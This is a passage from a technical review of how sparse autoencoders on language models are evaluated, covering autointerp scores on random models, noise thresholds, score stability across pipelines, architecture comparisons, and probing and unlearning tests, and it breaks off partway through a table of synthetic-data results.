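Llama-3.1-70B wrote the descriptions and judged 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Among the smaller Pythias, random models scored lower than trained ones, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. Detection, the method closest to SAEBench's, gave similar results. On Pythia-1B, the team also trained a very small SAE, twice as wide as the activation vector, with four active latents per token. It reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard SAE but had similar autointerp scores.

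A random network can produce describable latents because it does not scramble its input completely. Suppose an activation vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of the few concepts present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ outputs

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which has the same short list $z$ and merely new directions. An SAE can look for those as well as for the old ones. Real layers also contain non-linear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks both preserve this sparse structure and add to it, and they left open which effect matters more.

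Random initialisation preserves the identity of a word more easily than other concepts. In a randomly initialised Pythia-6.9B, one latent fired on "papers" in abrasive papers, essay papers and vehicle papers alike, and the explainer described it as the word "papers". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens by calculating its entropy, $-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Latents from random models tended to have lower entropy than those from the trained model, whose latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers. In the random models, the more tokens a latent fired on, the worse its description scored. The trained model also had latents that fired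 on many different tokens and still scored well, which the random models lacked. Averaging over all latents hides this difference.

Researchers who replied to the paper in early 2025 gave much the same explanation. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter wrote that single-token latents are the easiest to score because "activates on this token" is a simple hypothesis to test, and that all the random-model examples in the paper's appendix were single-token latents. Another researcher quoted there blamed the evaluation method and expected SAE latents from random models to be much worse. The thread also quotes Anthropic's 2023 check on a one-layer model with random weights, in which the SAE had many single-token latents and the team could make little sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the automated scores in that study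 did separate random from trained models.

The replies explain the result, but relying on the average score is still a problem. Heap and colleagues say their findings show that a high average score is insufficient proof that SAEs capture what trained models learn, not that SAEs fail to capture it. The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but its current title emphasizes the metrics instead of the SAEs. Better tests do distinguish trained models from random ones when the right answers are known. For example, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

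### Why random scores low and partly random scores high

Chanin's random SAE seems to contradict the other two studies, until one looks at which part is random in each case.

| Control | Encoder | Decoder | Input to the SAE | Autointerp result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled decoder (Chanin) | Trained | Trained, then shuffled | Trained model | 0.790, same as intact SAE |
| Random SAE (Chanin) | Random | Random | Trained model | 0.694, against 0.790 |
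| Soft-Frozen Decoder (Korznikov) | Trained | Near random start | Trained model | 0.88, against 0.90 |
| Frozen Encoder (Korznikov) | Random, with trained thresholds | Trained | Trained model | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Random model (Heap) | Trained | Trained | Random model | Similar to trained model at 6.9 billion parameters |
| Noise control (Heap) | Trained | Trained | Trained model fed noise | Near chance |

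Every SAE that scored about as well as its trained counterpart had a trained encoder and an input that represented the same word consistently. Scores fell when the encoder was random or when the input had no stable relation to the text. This pattern holds within each study, but the rows can't be ranked against each other because chance is 0.5 for Korznikov and Heap and about 0.7 for Chanin.

The RAVEL scores have a similar explanation. Shuffling the decoder cut the score from 0.697 to 0.290, whereas the Frozen Decoder SAE, whose decoder directions are entirely random, scored 0.554 against a baseline of 0.720. Its encoder was trained against those fixed directions and learned which ones to combine to rebuild an activation. Shuffling a finished SAE breaks this match between encoder and decoder. A good RAVEL score is therefore stronger evidence that the encoder and decoder work together than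 that the model uses the decoder's directions.

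## How large a difference in score must be

Suppose two trained SAEs have autointerp scores of 0.839 and 0.850. The second may have clearer latents, or its higher score may be due to chance in the evaluation.

### Scoring the same SAE again

Chanin scored the Gemma Scope SAE of width 65,000 five times, each time with a new random seed. The software therefore sampled a different set of latents in each run, and the language model's answers also varied. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread in the scores is reseed noise. The five scores averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

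Now suppose someone scores two SAEs once each. If reseed noise has standard deviation σ, each score has variance σ². The two errors are independent, so the difference between the scores has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2. If we knew σ exactly, 95% of the differences between equally good SAEs would lie within 1.96 × σ√2. Five runs give only an estimate, $s$, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with the matching value from Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of runs). That value is 2.776, which gives the smallest reliable difference:

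$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s = 3.93 \times 0.004 \approx 0.016$$

The threshold of 0.016 corresponds to one extra mistake by the judge for every four or five latents. The gap between 0.839 and 0.850 is 0.011, which is below the threshold. Two equally good SAEs would differ by at least 0.011 in about one comparison out of eight. The gap between 0.83 and 0.80 is nearly twice the threshold, so reseed noise is unlikely to explain it.

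Repeating the evaluation lowers the threshold. If each SAE gets $S$ runs, the variance of its average falls to σ²/S, and the threshold becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $t_{2S-2}$ is the value from the t-distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom, because both sets of runs now help to estimate the noise. Chanin gives this formula but then rounds it to multipliers that do not follow from it:

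| Runs per SAE | Multiplier from the formula | Threshold when s = 0.004 | Chanin's rounded multiplier | Threshold it would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 0.016 | 3.93 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 0.009 | 1.6 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.006 | 1.0 | 0.004 |

The 1.6 comes from using 1.96 in place of the t-value, and the 1.0 is too small even with 1.96. Averaging more runs still lowers the threshold when the correct multipliers are used. If 0.839 and 0.850 were each the average of three runs, the gap of 0.011 would exceed the threshold of 0.009. Chanin spent about $30 on language model calls for five runs on each of four SAEs, so an extra run on one SAE costs a dollar or two.

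The threshold is an estimate, because $s$ comes from only five runs and the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times $s$. A much larger σ is unlikely, since the other three SAEs that Chanin tested had standard deviations of 0.003 or 0.004. Chanin also expresses the noise as 0.5% of the mean score, which makes it look too small. A score of 0.839 is only 0.125 above the floor, and 0.004 is 3% of that.

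A developer who copies a baseline score from a published file and runs only the new SAE could shift the measured difference by most of a threshold. For the Gemma Scope SAE of width 16,000, Chanin's five runs averaged 0.820, while the result file published by SAEBench's developers gives 0.828. The gap is more than twice the standard deviation of 0.003 for that SAE, although Chanin describes all such discrepancies as well within the noise.

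### Where reseed noise comes from

Chanin repeated the test with the same 1,000 latents every time, so that only the rest of the evaluation varied. On the SAE of width 65,000, the standard deviation dropped from 0.004 to 0.002, which suggests that most of the noise comes from the choice of latents. It dropped less on two of the other SAEs and not at all on the fourth.

Fixing the latents can bias the score. If the fixed sample happens to contain easy latents, it will raise the SAE's score by the same amount in every run, so the runs will give consistent but wrong scores. On the two Gemma SAEs, the fixed sample scored 0.007 and 0.009 above the random samples' average. Two different SAEs also have different latents, so there is no common sample to fix.

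If latents are the main source of noise, the noise should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number sampled. Chanin's smaller runs, which used 200 latents of the 16,000-wide SAE, allow a rough check. The expected standard deviation is 0.003 × √5 ≈ 0.007, and the standard deviations across three runs were 0.010 for the trained SAE and 0.005 for its copy with a shuffled decoder.

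This lets a reader judge papers that use small samples. *C²R* reports that its training penalty does not significantly affect the autointerp score. The paper scores only 128 latents per SAE, so the standard deviation would be about 0.004 × √(1000/128) ≈ 0.011, and the threshold for a single run about 0.044. The evaluation could easily have missed a real change of 0.03 in either direction. For 200 latents the threshold is about 0.035, so the gap of 0.02 that Korznikov and colleagues found between a fully trained SAE and one with a near-random decoder is also too small to distinguish from noise. Both calculations assume that scores vary as much across latents in those set-ups as in SAEBench's.

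### Training the SAE again

Repeatedly evaluating an SAE shows how precise its score is. But a claim that one architecture beats another also applies to SAEs that haven't been trained yet, and training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different latents.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. A latent counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The stable latents got higher SAEBench autointerp scores than the unstable ones, so a run that happened to end up with more unstable latents would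 have a lower average score.

Chanin tested how much this matters when the SAEs are similar, as they usually are when a developer is tuning a design. The test used four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, all of width 32,768 and with an average of 100 active latents. They differed in how many nested widths, from one to four, the software sampled at each training step. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds and scored nine snapshots of every run, which gave 108 scores. These calculations then divided the variance among three sources:

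- The variance between the four variants' averages made up 16% of the total.
- The variance between training seeds of the same variant made up 11%.
- The variance between snapshots of the same run made up 72%.

Noise alone produces some variance between the variants' averages. In Chanin's simulations of pure noise, the variant's share of the variance exceeded 10% about one time in fifty and 20% less than one time in a thousand. Chanin therefore treats 16% as weak evidence of a real difference. The share exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 scores in the test, and four of those measured reconstruction or the fraction of latents still alive.

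The split probably understates the signal, because the variance between snapshots includes real improvement during training as well as noise. The 11% share for training seeds is also close to the 8% that snapshot variance alone would produce (72% averaged over nine snapshots). For these SAEs, retraining may therefore have added little noise beyond what evaluation already has, though three seeds are too few to be sure.

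Across the three seeds, two different variants got the top autointerp score. If the four variants were equally good, this would be the most likely result, with a probability of 56%. The full rankings are more informative. The average rank correlation between seeds was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and equally good variants would produce a correlation that high only about one time in twenty. For squared reconstruction error, the correlation was 1. The autointerp score therefore contains some information about which variant is better, but a developer who trains each variant once can't rely on it to find the best.

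Chanin also compared four SAEs that differ a lot: a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 50 and with 100 active latents. Chanin divided the standard deviation between the SAEs' average scores by the standard deviation of each SAE's scores around its own training curve. This signal-to-noise ratio was 1.8 for autointerp and 14.2 for squared reconstruction error. Chanin writes that with ratios this low, picking a winner from one checkpoint is "roughly a coin flip". For autointerp that is too pessimistic. If the SAEs' true scores and the noise both follow normal distributions, the chance of ranking two randomly chosen SAEs correctly is

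$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(\text{ratio})}{\pi}$$

which is 84% for a ratio of 1.8 and 98% for 14.2. A coin flip would need a ratio of zero. Still, being wrong in one comparison out of six is a lot for SAEs this different, and each of the four had only one training seed.

### Changing the text, the examples, the explainer and the wording

All of Chanin's tests use SAEBench's procedure. Papers that use other procedures choose their own text, examples and language models, and van der Ben and colleagues studied how much these choices matter. They used SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual language model, and four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They changed one thing at a time and scored up to 267 latents per condition:

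- the text: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code
- the draw: five random selections of ten sequences from each latent's 100 strongest
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases

Gemini Flash was the judge throughout. To measure whether a latent keeps its score when one of these changes, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

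$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between latents}}{\text{variance between latents} + \text{variance within a latent}}$$

Suppose three latents score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on one draw. If they get the same scores on the next draw, the ICC is 1. If the first and third swap scores, the average is still 0.7, but the ICC shows no agreement. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no agreement. The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

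| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description barely changes most scores, except for fuzzing, but new text or new examples change them a great deal. A low ICC across types of text may not be a fault in the score, since a latent may really respond to something in code that has no counterpart on Wikipedia. That explanation doesn't apply to a low ICC across draws from the same text.

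Detection's ICC across draws is low partly because the latents' scores hardly differed in this test. The judge classifies ten active and ten inactive texts, so the score moves in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation between latents was only 0.05 to 0.06, or about one answer. A low ICC can result from small differences between latents as well as from large noise.

Simulation has a worse problem, because its average over all latents changes widely between draws. On Pythia-160M the five averages were 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124, though with some 240 latents, independent random draws would move the average by only about 0.02. On Apertus-8B they were 0.151, 0.205, 0.459, 0.085 and −0.128, nearly the same levels in the same order. Two unrelated models would not match like this by chance. The likely cause is that each draw applied one random seed to every latent and so took the same positions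 from each latent's list of strong sequences. If so, much of the variance between draws comes from sharing the seed and would shrink if every latent had its own.

The descriptions changed much less than the simulation scores. For one latent in Pythia-160M, the explainer described algebraic equations in nearly the same words for all five draws. The simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, while the detection score was 0.650 every time.

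### Do the same latents come out on top?

Researchers often care more about the best-scoring latents than the average, so van der Ben and colleagues also checked whether two conditions produce the same top ten. They calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and divided it by its value for random lists. This ratio is called lift, and a lift of 1 means the two lists overlap no more than random lists would.

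With 250 latents, two random top tens have an index of about 10/490 ≈ 0.02. Two lists that share one latent have an index of 1/19 ≈ 0.05 and a lift of about 2.6. For detection, the average lift across draws was 2.1 on Pythia-160M and 1.0 on Apertus-8B, so two top tens shared fewer than one latent on average. Across paraphrases on Pythia-160M, the lift was 43, which corresponds to about nine shared latents out of ten. Detection's coarse scale probably contributes to the low overlap across draws, because many latents tie and their order is arbitrary.

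### Is the pipeline a bigger influence than the architecture?

Van der Ben and colleagues mainly conclude that pipeline choices account for more of the variance in scores than SAE architecture does. This conclusion has started to circulate in short form. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, cites the study as finding that pipeline settings "move scores more than architecture does".

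To reach it, they fitted a model in which each factor adds its own random shift to the score, and estimated the variance of each shift. They then compared the sum of the four pipeline variances with the variance for architecture, based on three SAEs per model: BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU. For detection, the shares were:

| Source of variance | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 60% | 46% |
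| Draw | 20% | 17% |
| Explainer | 11% | 9% |
| Wording | 8% | 13% |
| Architecture | 1% | 15% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different ones, such as 11% for architecture and 50% for text on Apertus-8B, though the order is much the same. The five shares add up to 100%, so they leave out the variance between latents, even though the paper's formula for the total includes it.

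Comparing the sum of four pipeline factors with architecture alone favors the pipeline. When the factors are compared individually on Apertus-8B, architecture matters more for detection than the explainer or the wording, and about as much as the draw. The shares also depend on which conditions the researchers chose. Including GitHub code alongside web text increases the text variance, and including an SAE with random weights would have increased the architecture variance.

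Three SAEs are also very few for estimating a variance. If architecture effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. The published interval for Apertus-8B, 9% to 23%, is far too narrow to include this uncertainty. On Pythia-160M, the conclusion that the pipeline contributes more variance than architecture still holds, because 40 times 1% is less than the pipeline's 99%. On Apertus-8B, an architecture variance six times the estimate would reverse that conclusion.

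The three Apertus SAEs also differ in more than architecture. The Matryoshka SAE has 51,200 latents and the others have 65,536, and training lasted between 140,000 and 300,000 steps. The ReLU SAE has roughly 4,000 latents active on each token, about 6% of its total, compared with 160 for each of the other two.

Van der Ben and colleagues report differences between architectures as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On Pythia-160M the largest effect was 0.44, between the Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs on simulation, and the same pair differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing. On Apertus-8B, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.700 on detection and the Matryoshka SAE 0.619. With the published standard deviations, this gives a d of about 0.7, which is more than medium, although van der Ben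 and colleagues describe all the effects on that model as small.

Even that gap may not come from the architecture. In two other experiments, van der Ben and colleagues scored the same BatchTopK SAE with the same explainer and source of text, and it averaged 0.617 in one and 0.703 in the other. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust comparisons between papers that used different pipelines, but it does not establish how large architecture effects are.

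### Stable averages of unstable latents

Chanin found that an SAE's autointerp score barely moves when the evaluation is repeated, and van der Ben and colleagues found that the detection scores of single latents hardly persist from one draw to the next. Both can be true because averaging over 1,000 latents divides the random error of a single latent by √1000, or about 32. A standard deviation of 0.004 in the average corresponds to about 0.13 per latent, or nearly two of the 14 answers. Van der Ben and colleagues' average detection scores were about as stable as Chanin's, ranging from 0.611 to 0.629 on Pythia-160M and from 0.599 to 0.604 on Apertus-8B.

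Chanin's figures also give a rough estimate of the ICC for SAEBench's own score. The variance of the average includes both real differences between latents and noise within each latent when the latents are random, but only the noise when they are fixed. For the SAE of width 65,000, the ICC would be 1 − (0.002/0.004)² = 0.75, much higher than the ICCs for draws in the table. The same calculation gives 0, 0.44 and 0.56 for the other three SAEs, so it is too imprecise to show whether SAEBench's scores for single latents are reliable.

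The three kinds of instability matter for different purposes. A developer who compares two SAEs using the same software, text and models mostly needs to account for reseed noise, because a setting that raises both scores equally does not change the difference between them. The 0.016 threshold applies to this case. To claim that the architecture caused the difference, the developer also needs several training runs of each design.

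When scores come from two different papers, differences between the pipelines can also shift them, by much more than 0.016. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist for this reason. They did not test the choice of judge, which is another source of variation. *C²R* reports somewhat reassuring correlations between scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, ranging from 0.81 to 0.94 depending on the training method.

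The instability of single latents matters most to a researcher who uses the score to pick latents for steering or for closer study. Averaging several draws helps, and the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing gives the number needed. If one draw has an ICC of $r$, the average of $m$ draws has an ICC of

$$\frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Starting from the detection results across draws, an ICC of 0.75 would take 14 draws per latent on Pythia-160M and 40 on Apertus-8B.

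## Comparing architectures, and whether probing and unlearning agree

Two SAEs' autointerp scores can differ by more than the noise threshold for reasons other than architecture, such as L0 or training data. Even if the architecture caused the difference, the higher-scoring SAE may be no better for probing or unlearning.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE in their suite on the same 500 million tokens and varied only the architecture, the width and the L0. Comparisons between published SAEs are seldom this well controlled. The Gemma Scope SAEs, for example, differ from SAEBench's own in training text, number of training tokens and passage length, so a gap between the two sets is weak evidence about architecture.

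The baseline also needs a good training recipe. In the December 2024 beta release of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than the newer designs. Karvonen and colleagues then improved their ReLU training, and in the next release the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They think the earlier result came from a large share of dead latents. A developer who tunes a new design but trains the baseline with an old recipe could easily publish a ranking that later reverses.

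L0 needs the most care, which is why Karvonen and colleagues recommend a sweep from 20 to 200 for every design. Suppose design X scores 0.840 at an L0 of 50 and 0.810 at an L0 of 110, and the only SAE of design Y scores 0.825 at an L0 of 90. Y scores below the first X SAE and above the second. Linear interpolation between the two X scores gives 0.820 at an L0 of 90, so Y is ahead by 0.005, which is well within the noise.

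A small gap between two designs that persists across the whole L0 sweep is better evidence of a real difference than a larger gap at one L0 value. If the designs were equally good and the errors independent, the same one would lead at all six values with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

Even when trained on the same tokens, wider SAEs use more compute and may need more tokens to converge. Karvonen and colleagues tracked SAEs of width 16,000 and found that many scores were close to their final values after 50 million tokens, but they suggest that wide SAEs could gain from longer training.

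### What SAEBench found by architecture, L0 and width

Among the widest SAEs in the suite (65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B), the Matryoshka SAE does best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at L0 values from 40 to 200. The ReLU SAE does worse than the other designs on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. The autointerp score is not among the metrics where Matryoshka leads or ReLU trails. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated interpretability often does not clearly distinguish architectures, which fits the near-ties in ratings before 2025. It does distinguish SAEs from cruder alternatives, since Gemma Scope latents scored far above a model's neurons, the principal components of its activations and the raw entries of its activation vectors.

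L0 and width have clearer effects on the autointerp score than architecture does. Scores tend to be higher at low L0. They also rise with width for every architecture, and in the Gemma Scope SAEs they keep rising up to a million latents. Part of both trends may be an artefact, since the floor of the score is also highest for wide, sparse SAEs.

The link with L0 may depend on the training method. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs of width 65,536 on Gemma-2-2B, and those with an L0 of 128 tended to score lower on SAEBench's autointerp test than those with an L0 of 32. They then trained a single SAE to reconstruct well from its k strongest latents, for every k from 1 to 128. Its autointerp score was almost the same at both L0 values, which they credit to the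 new loss. The result comes from one SAE on one model, but it suggests that a higher L0 need not make latents harder to describe.

Other scores respond to the same two settings differently:

| Score (higher is better) | As width grows | Where L0 gives the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| Autointerp | Rises | Low |
| Loss recovered | Rises | High |
| Absorption | Worsens, though only slightly for Matryoshka | High |
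| SCR | Worsens for most designs, improves for Matryoshka and ReLU | Moderate, about 20 to 200 |
| TPP | Worsens in Gemma Scope | High, above 400 |
| RAVEL | No general trend reported | High, above 400 |
| Sparse probing | Changes little | Often moderate |

Karvonen and colleagues call an L0 of 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise. Matryoshka's advantages mostly disappear above an L0 of 200, and its lead on SCR does not appear in Pythia-160M. They attribute the missing lead to the model's size, because a model that small probably represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test.

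Most designs still scored worse on SCR as width increased when Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with between 5 and 500 latents switched off. The main results switch off 20 latents at every width, which is a smaller share of a wider SAE and could have explained the decline. They suspect that a wide SAE splits a concept such as gender over many specific latents, or loses parts of it to absorption. ReLU SAEs improved with width, but from the lowest scores of any design.

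A developer who quadruples the width of a BatchTopK SAE can expect a better autointerp score and worse absorption. Both results may be correct, because narrow latents are easy to describe and an SAE full of them may lack a single reliable latent for a general concept.

### How sparsity can create or hide agreement

The natural way to check whether two scores agree is to calculate their correlation over many SAEs. When the SAEs differ in L0, the answer can be badly wrong. In this made-up example, designs X and Y each have three SAEs, and P and Q are two other scores:

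| SAE | L0 | Autointerp | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Y | 40 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| X | 80 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Y | 80 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| X | 160 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Y | 160 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Over all six SAEs, the correlation between autointerp and P is +0.95, but only because both scores fall as L0 rises. At every L0, X does better on autointerp and Y does better on P, so a developer choosing between the designs would reach opposite conclusions from the two scores. Conversely, the correlation between autointerp and Q is −0.95, although the same design does better on both at every L0.

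Subtracting the average score at each L0 before calculating the correlation removes this effect. The correlation then becomes −1 for P and +1 for Q. Width needs the same correction. Pooling all of SAEBench's SAEs would lower the correlation between autointerp and RAVEL or TPP, regardless of which designs are better, because autointerp scores are higher at low L0 while RAVEL and TPP scores are higher at high L0.

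### Sparse probing

SAEBench's probing test has 35 yes-or-no questions from five datasets, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a file contains Python code. The software averages each latent's activation over a text, picks the k latents whose averages differ most between the "yes" and "no" texts, and trains a simple classifier on them. Every SAE beats the 0.65 baseline, which uses a single entry of the activation vector. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores otherwise vary little with architecture, width or L0. At k = 1, the best of the widest SAEs are ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200, the design with the worst reconstruction.

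Some differences barely affect autointerp scores but show up clearly in probing. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on the same model with its initial random weights. The SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher on autointerp but much higher on probing. Some of the probing gap comes from the language models rather than the SAEs, since a classifier trained directly on the activations was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one.

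Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help with probing at all in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 classification datasets and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B, using either the activation vector or the 16 or 128 most relevant Gemma Scope latents. The ordinary probes, trained on activation vectors, included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation result, once from the ordinary methods alone and once from the ordinary methods and SAE probes together, and compared the two picks on test data.

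With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that might suit SAEs, cutting the training examples to as few as two, unbalancing the classes and flipping some labels. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these settings, and the results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar. An earlier test at Anthropic had slightly favoured SAE probes. It used one dataset and took each latent's highest activation over the whole text, whereas the probes here read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on 60 datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time instead of 2.2%. Against a better ordinary probe that also reads every token, they won 8.7% of the time.

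These results do not show that autointerp fails to predict probing, because a score could rank SAEs correctly even if all of them lose to logistic regression. Three other findings bear on that question more directly:

- SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, while autointerp scores tend to be higher at low L0. Width hardly mattered.
- Across eight architectures from SAEBench's suite, counting two versions of ReLU, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Each design's result was the best over its L0 values, which also rewards luck.
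- The descriptions of single latents were an uneven guide to what those latents could classify.

One latent in the last group had the description "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", and it detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUC dropped to 0.64, because the latent does not fire on the French phrase. SAEBench's judge would probably miss this failure, since a random sample of mostly English text rarely mentions living rooms in French. A researcher choosing latents by description would also have passed over one labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", which separated places in Italy from other places with an AUC of 0.989.

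Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model, o1, rank eight latents per task by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then dropped the ones it ranked lowest. On shifted test data, this raised AUC in two tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, and lowered it in a third. In the living-room task, the latent that o1 ranked last, whose description was about laboratory equipment, did best on the French sentences.

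SAEBench has since added the collection of 113 datasets as a second probing test, *sae-probes*, which also tunes its classifiers more carefully. Chanin found it the most reliable test in the audit. Its reseed noise is about 0.001 at k = 1, against 0.009 for the original probing test on the same SAE. Its signal-to-noise ratio on four very different SAEs is between 5.4 and 6.6, against 2.8 to 4.2 for the original test and 1.8 for autointerp. Apart from the reconstruction measures, only *sae-probes* and RAVEL showed a clear difference between the four similar Matryoshka SAEs. If autointerp correlates weakly with the original probing test, noise could therefore be largely responsible, and *sae-probes* is the better test of whether autointerp and probing agree.

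### Unlearning

SAEBench's unlearning test adapts a method that Farrell, Lau and Conmy published in 2024. It compares text about dangerous biology with ordinary Wikipedia text, 1,024 sequences of each, and works as follows:

1. Discard every latent that fires on the Wikipedia text more often than a set frequency, either 0.001 or 0.01.
2. From the rest, take the 10 or 20 latents that fire most often on the biology text.
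3. Whenever one of these latents fires while the model is answering questions, replace its activation with a negative number: −25, −50, −100 or −200.

Suppose a latent for viral proteins fires at 3. Normally the decoder adds 3 times the latent's direction to the reconstruction. With the activation clamped at −50, it adds −50 times the direction, a shift of 53 away from the concept. Setting the activation to zero, as SCR and TPP do, would shift the vector by only 3. Clamping shifts the vector so far that editing a few latents can disrupt knowledge the SAE has spread over many. Karvonen and colleagues give this as a reason for setting latents to zero in their own tests.

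The choices in the list make 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 settings. For each one, the evaluation measures accuracy on WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and on four unrelated subjects from the general-knowledge test MMLU (US history, geography, computer science and human ageing). It uses only questions that the unedited model answers correctly in every ordering of the options, so accuracy starts at 100%. It then discards any setting that lowers MMLU accuracy to 99% or less. The lowest remaining WMDP-bio accuracy determines the score. If that is 80%, the edited model gets a fifth of the hazardous-biology questions wrong while still answering more than 99% of the MMLU questions correctly.

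The unlearning test is narrow because Gemma-2-2B lacks the knowledge to do well on most existing unlearning test sets, and Karvonen and colleagues could use only one. The score is also the best of up to 16 attempts on the same questions, which favours lucky settings. Chanin did not audit it, so it has no noise threshold like those for the other scores. A score close to zero may also reflect the layer rather than the SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, the autointerp scores of the Gemma Scope SAEs rose with width, but their unlearning scores were near zero at every width.

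Neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Chanin reports a correlation between autointerp and unlearning scores. A reader could calculate one from SAEBench's evaluations, which are in the public results browser on Neuronpedia. The calculation would need to compare SAEs at the same layer, width and L0, and it would still rest on one set of questions about one subject.

Autointerp scores and unlearning performance are probably only weakly linked. The unlearning evaluation selects latents by how often they fire on biology text and ignores their explanations, so a latent that is hard to interpret can still work well if it doesn't fire on Wikipedia text. Clamping also acts through the decoder, which the autointerp score doesn't use. SAEs are not strong at either unlearning or probing. Kantamneni and colleagues cite Farrell, Lau and Conmy's study as a negative result because clamping latents removed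 knowledge less effectively than the other methods tested.

### Testing the tests where the answer is known

When two scores disagree, at least one is a poor guide to quality, but the disagreement doesn't show which. To find out, Chanin used synthetic activations, which a program builds by adding up known directions. The synthetic model has 16,384 concepts, some arranged in hierarchies. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it, from five architectures at seven L0 values each. Each SAE has only 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumes that it learns roughly the 4,096 most common concepts.

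Because the true directions are known, the quality of each SAE can be measured directly by pairing each decoder direction with a different true concept and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. Chanin then built synthetic versions of probing, TPP and SCR and calculated the rank correlation between each score and this true quality. A good score should have a high correlation when the test uses concepts the SAEs can represent, and a correlation near zero on the control, which uses rare concepts they cannot represent.

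| Test | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, control | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents off) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, control | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents off) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

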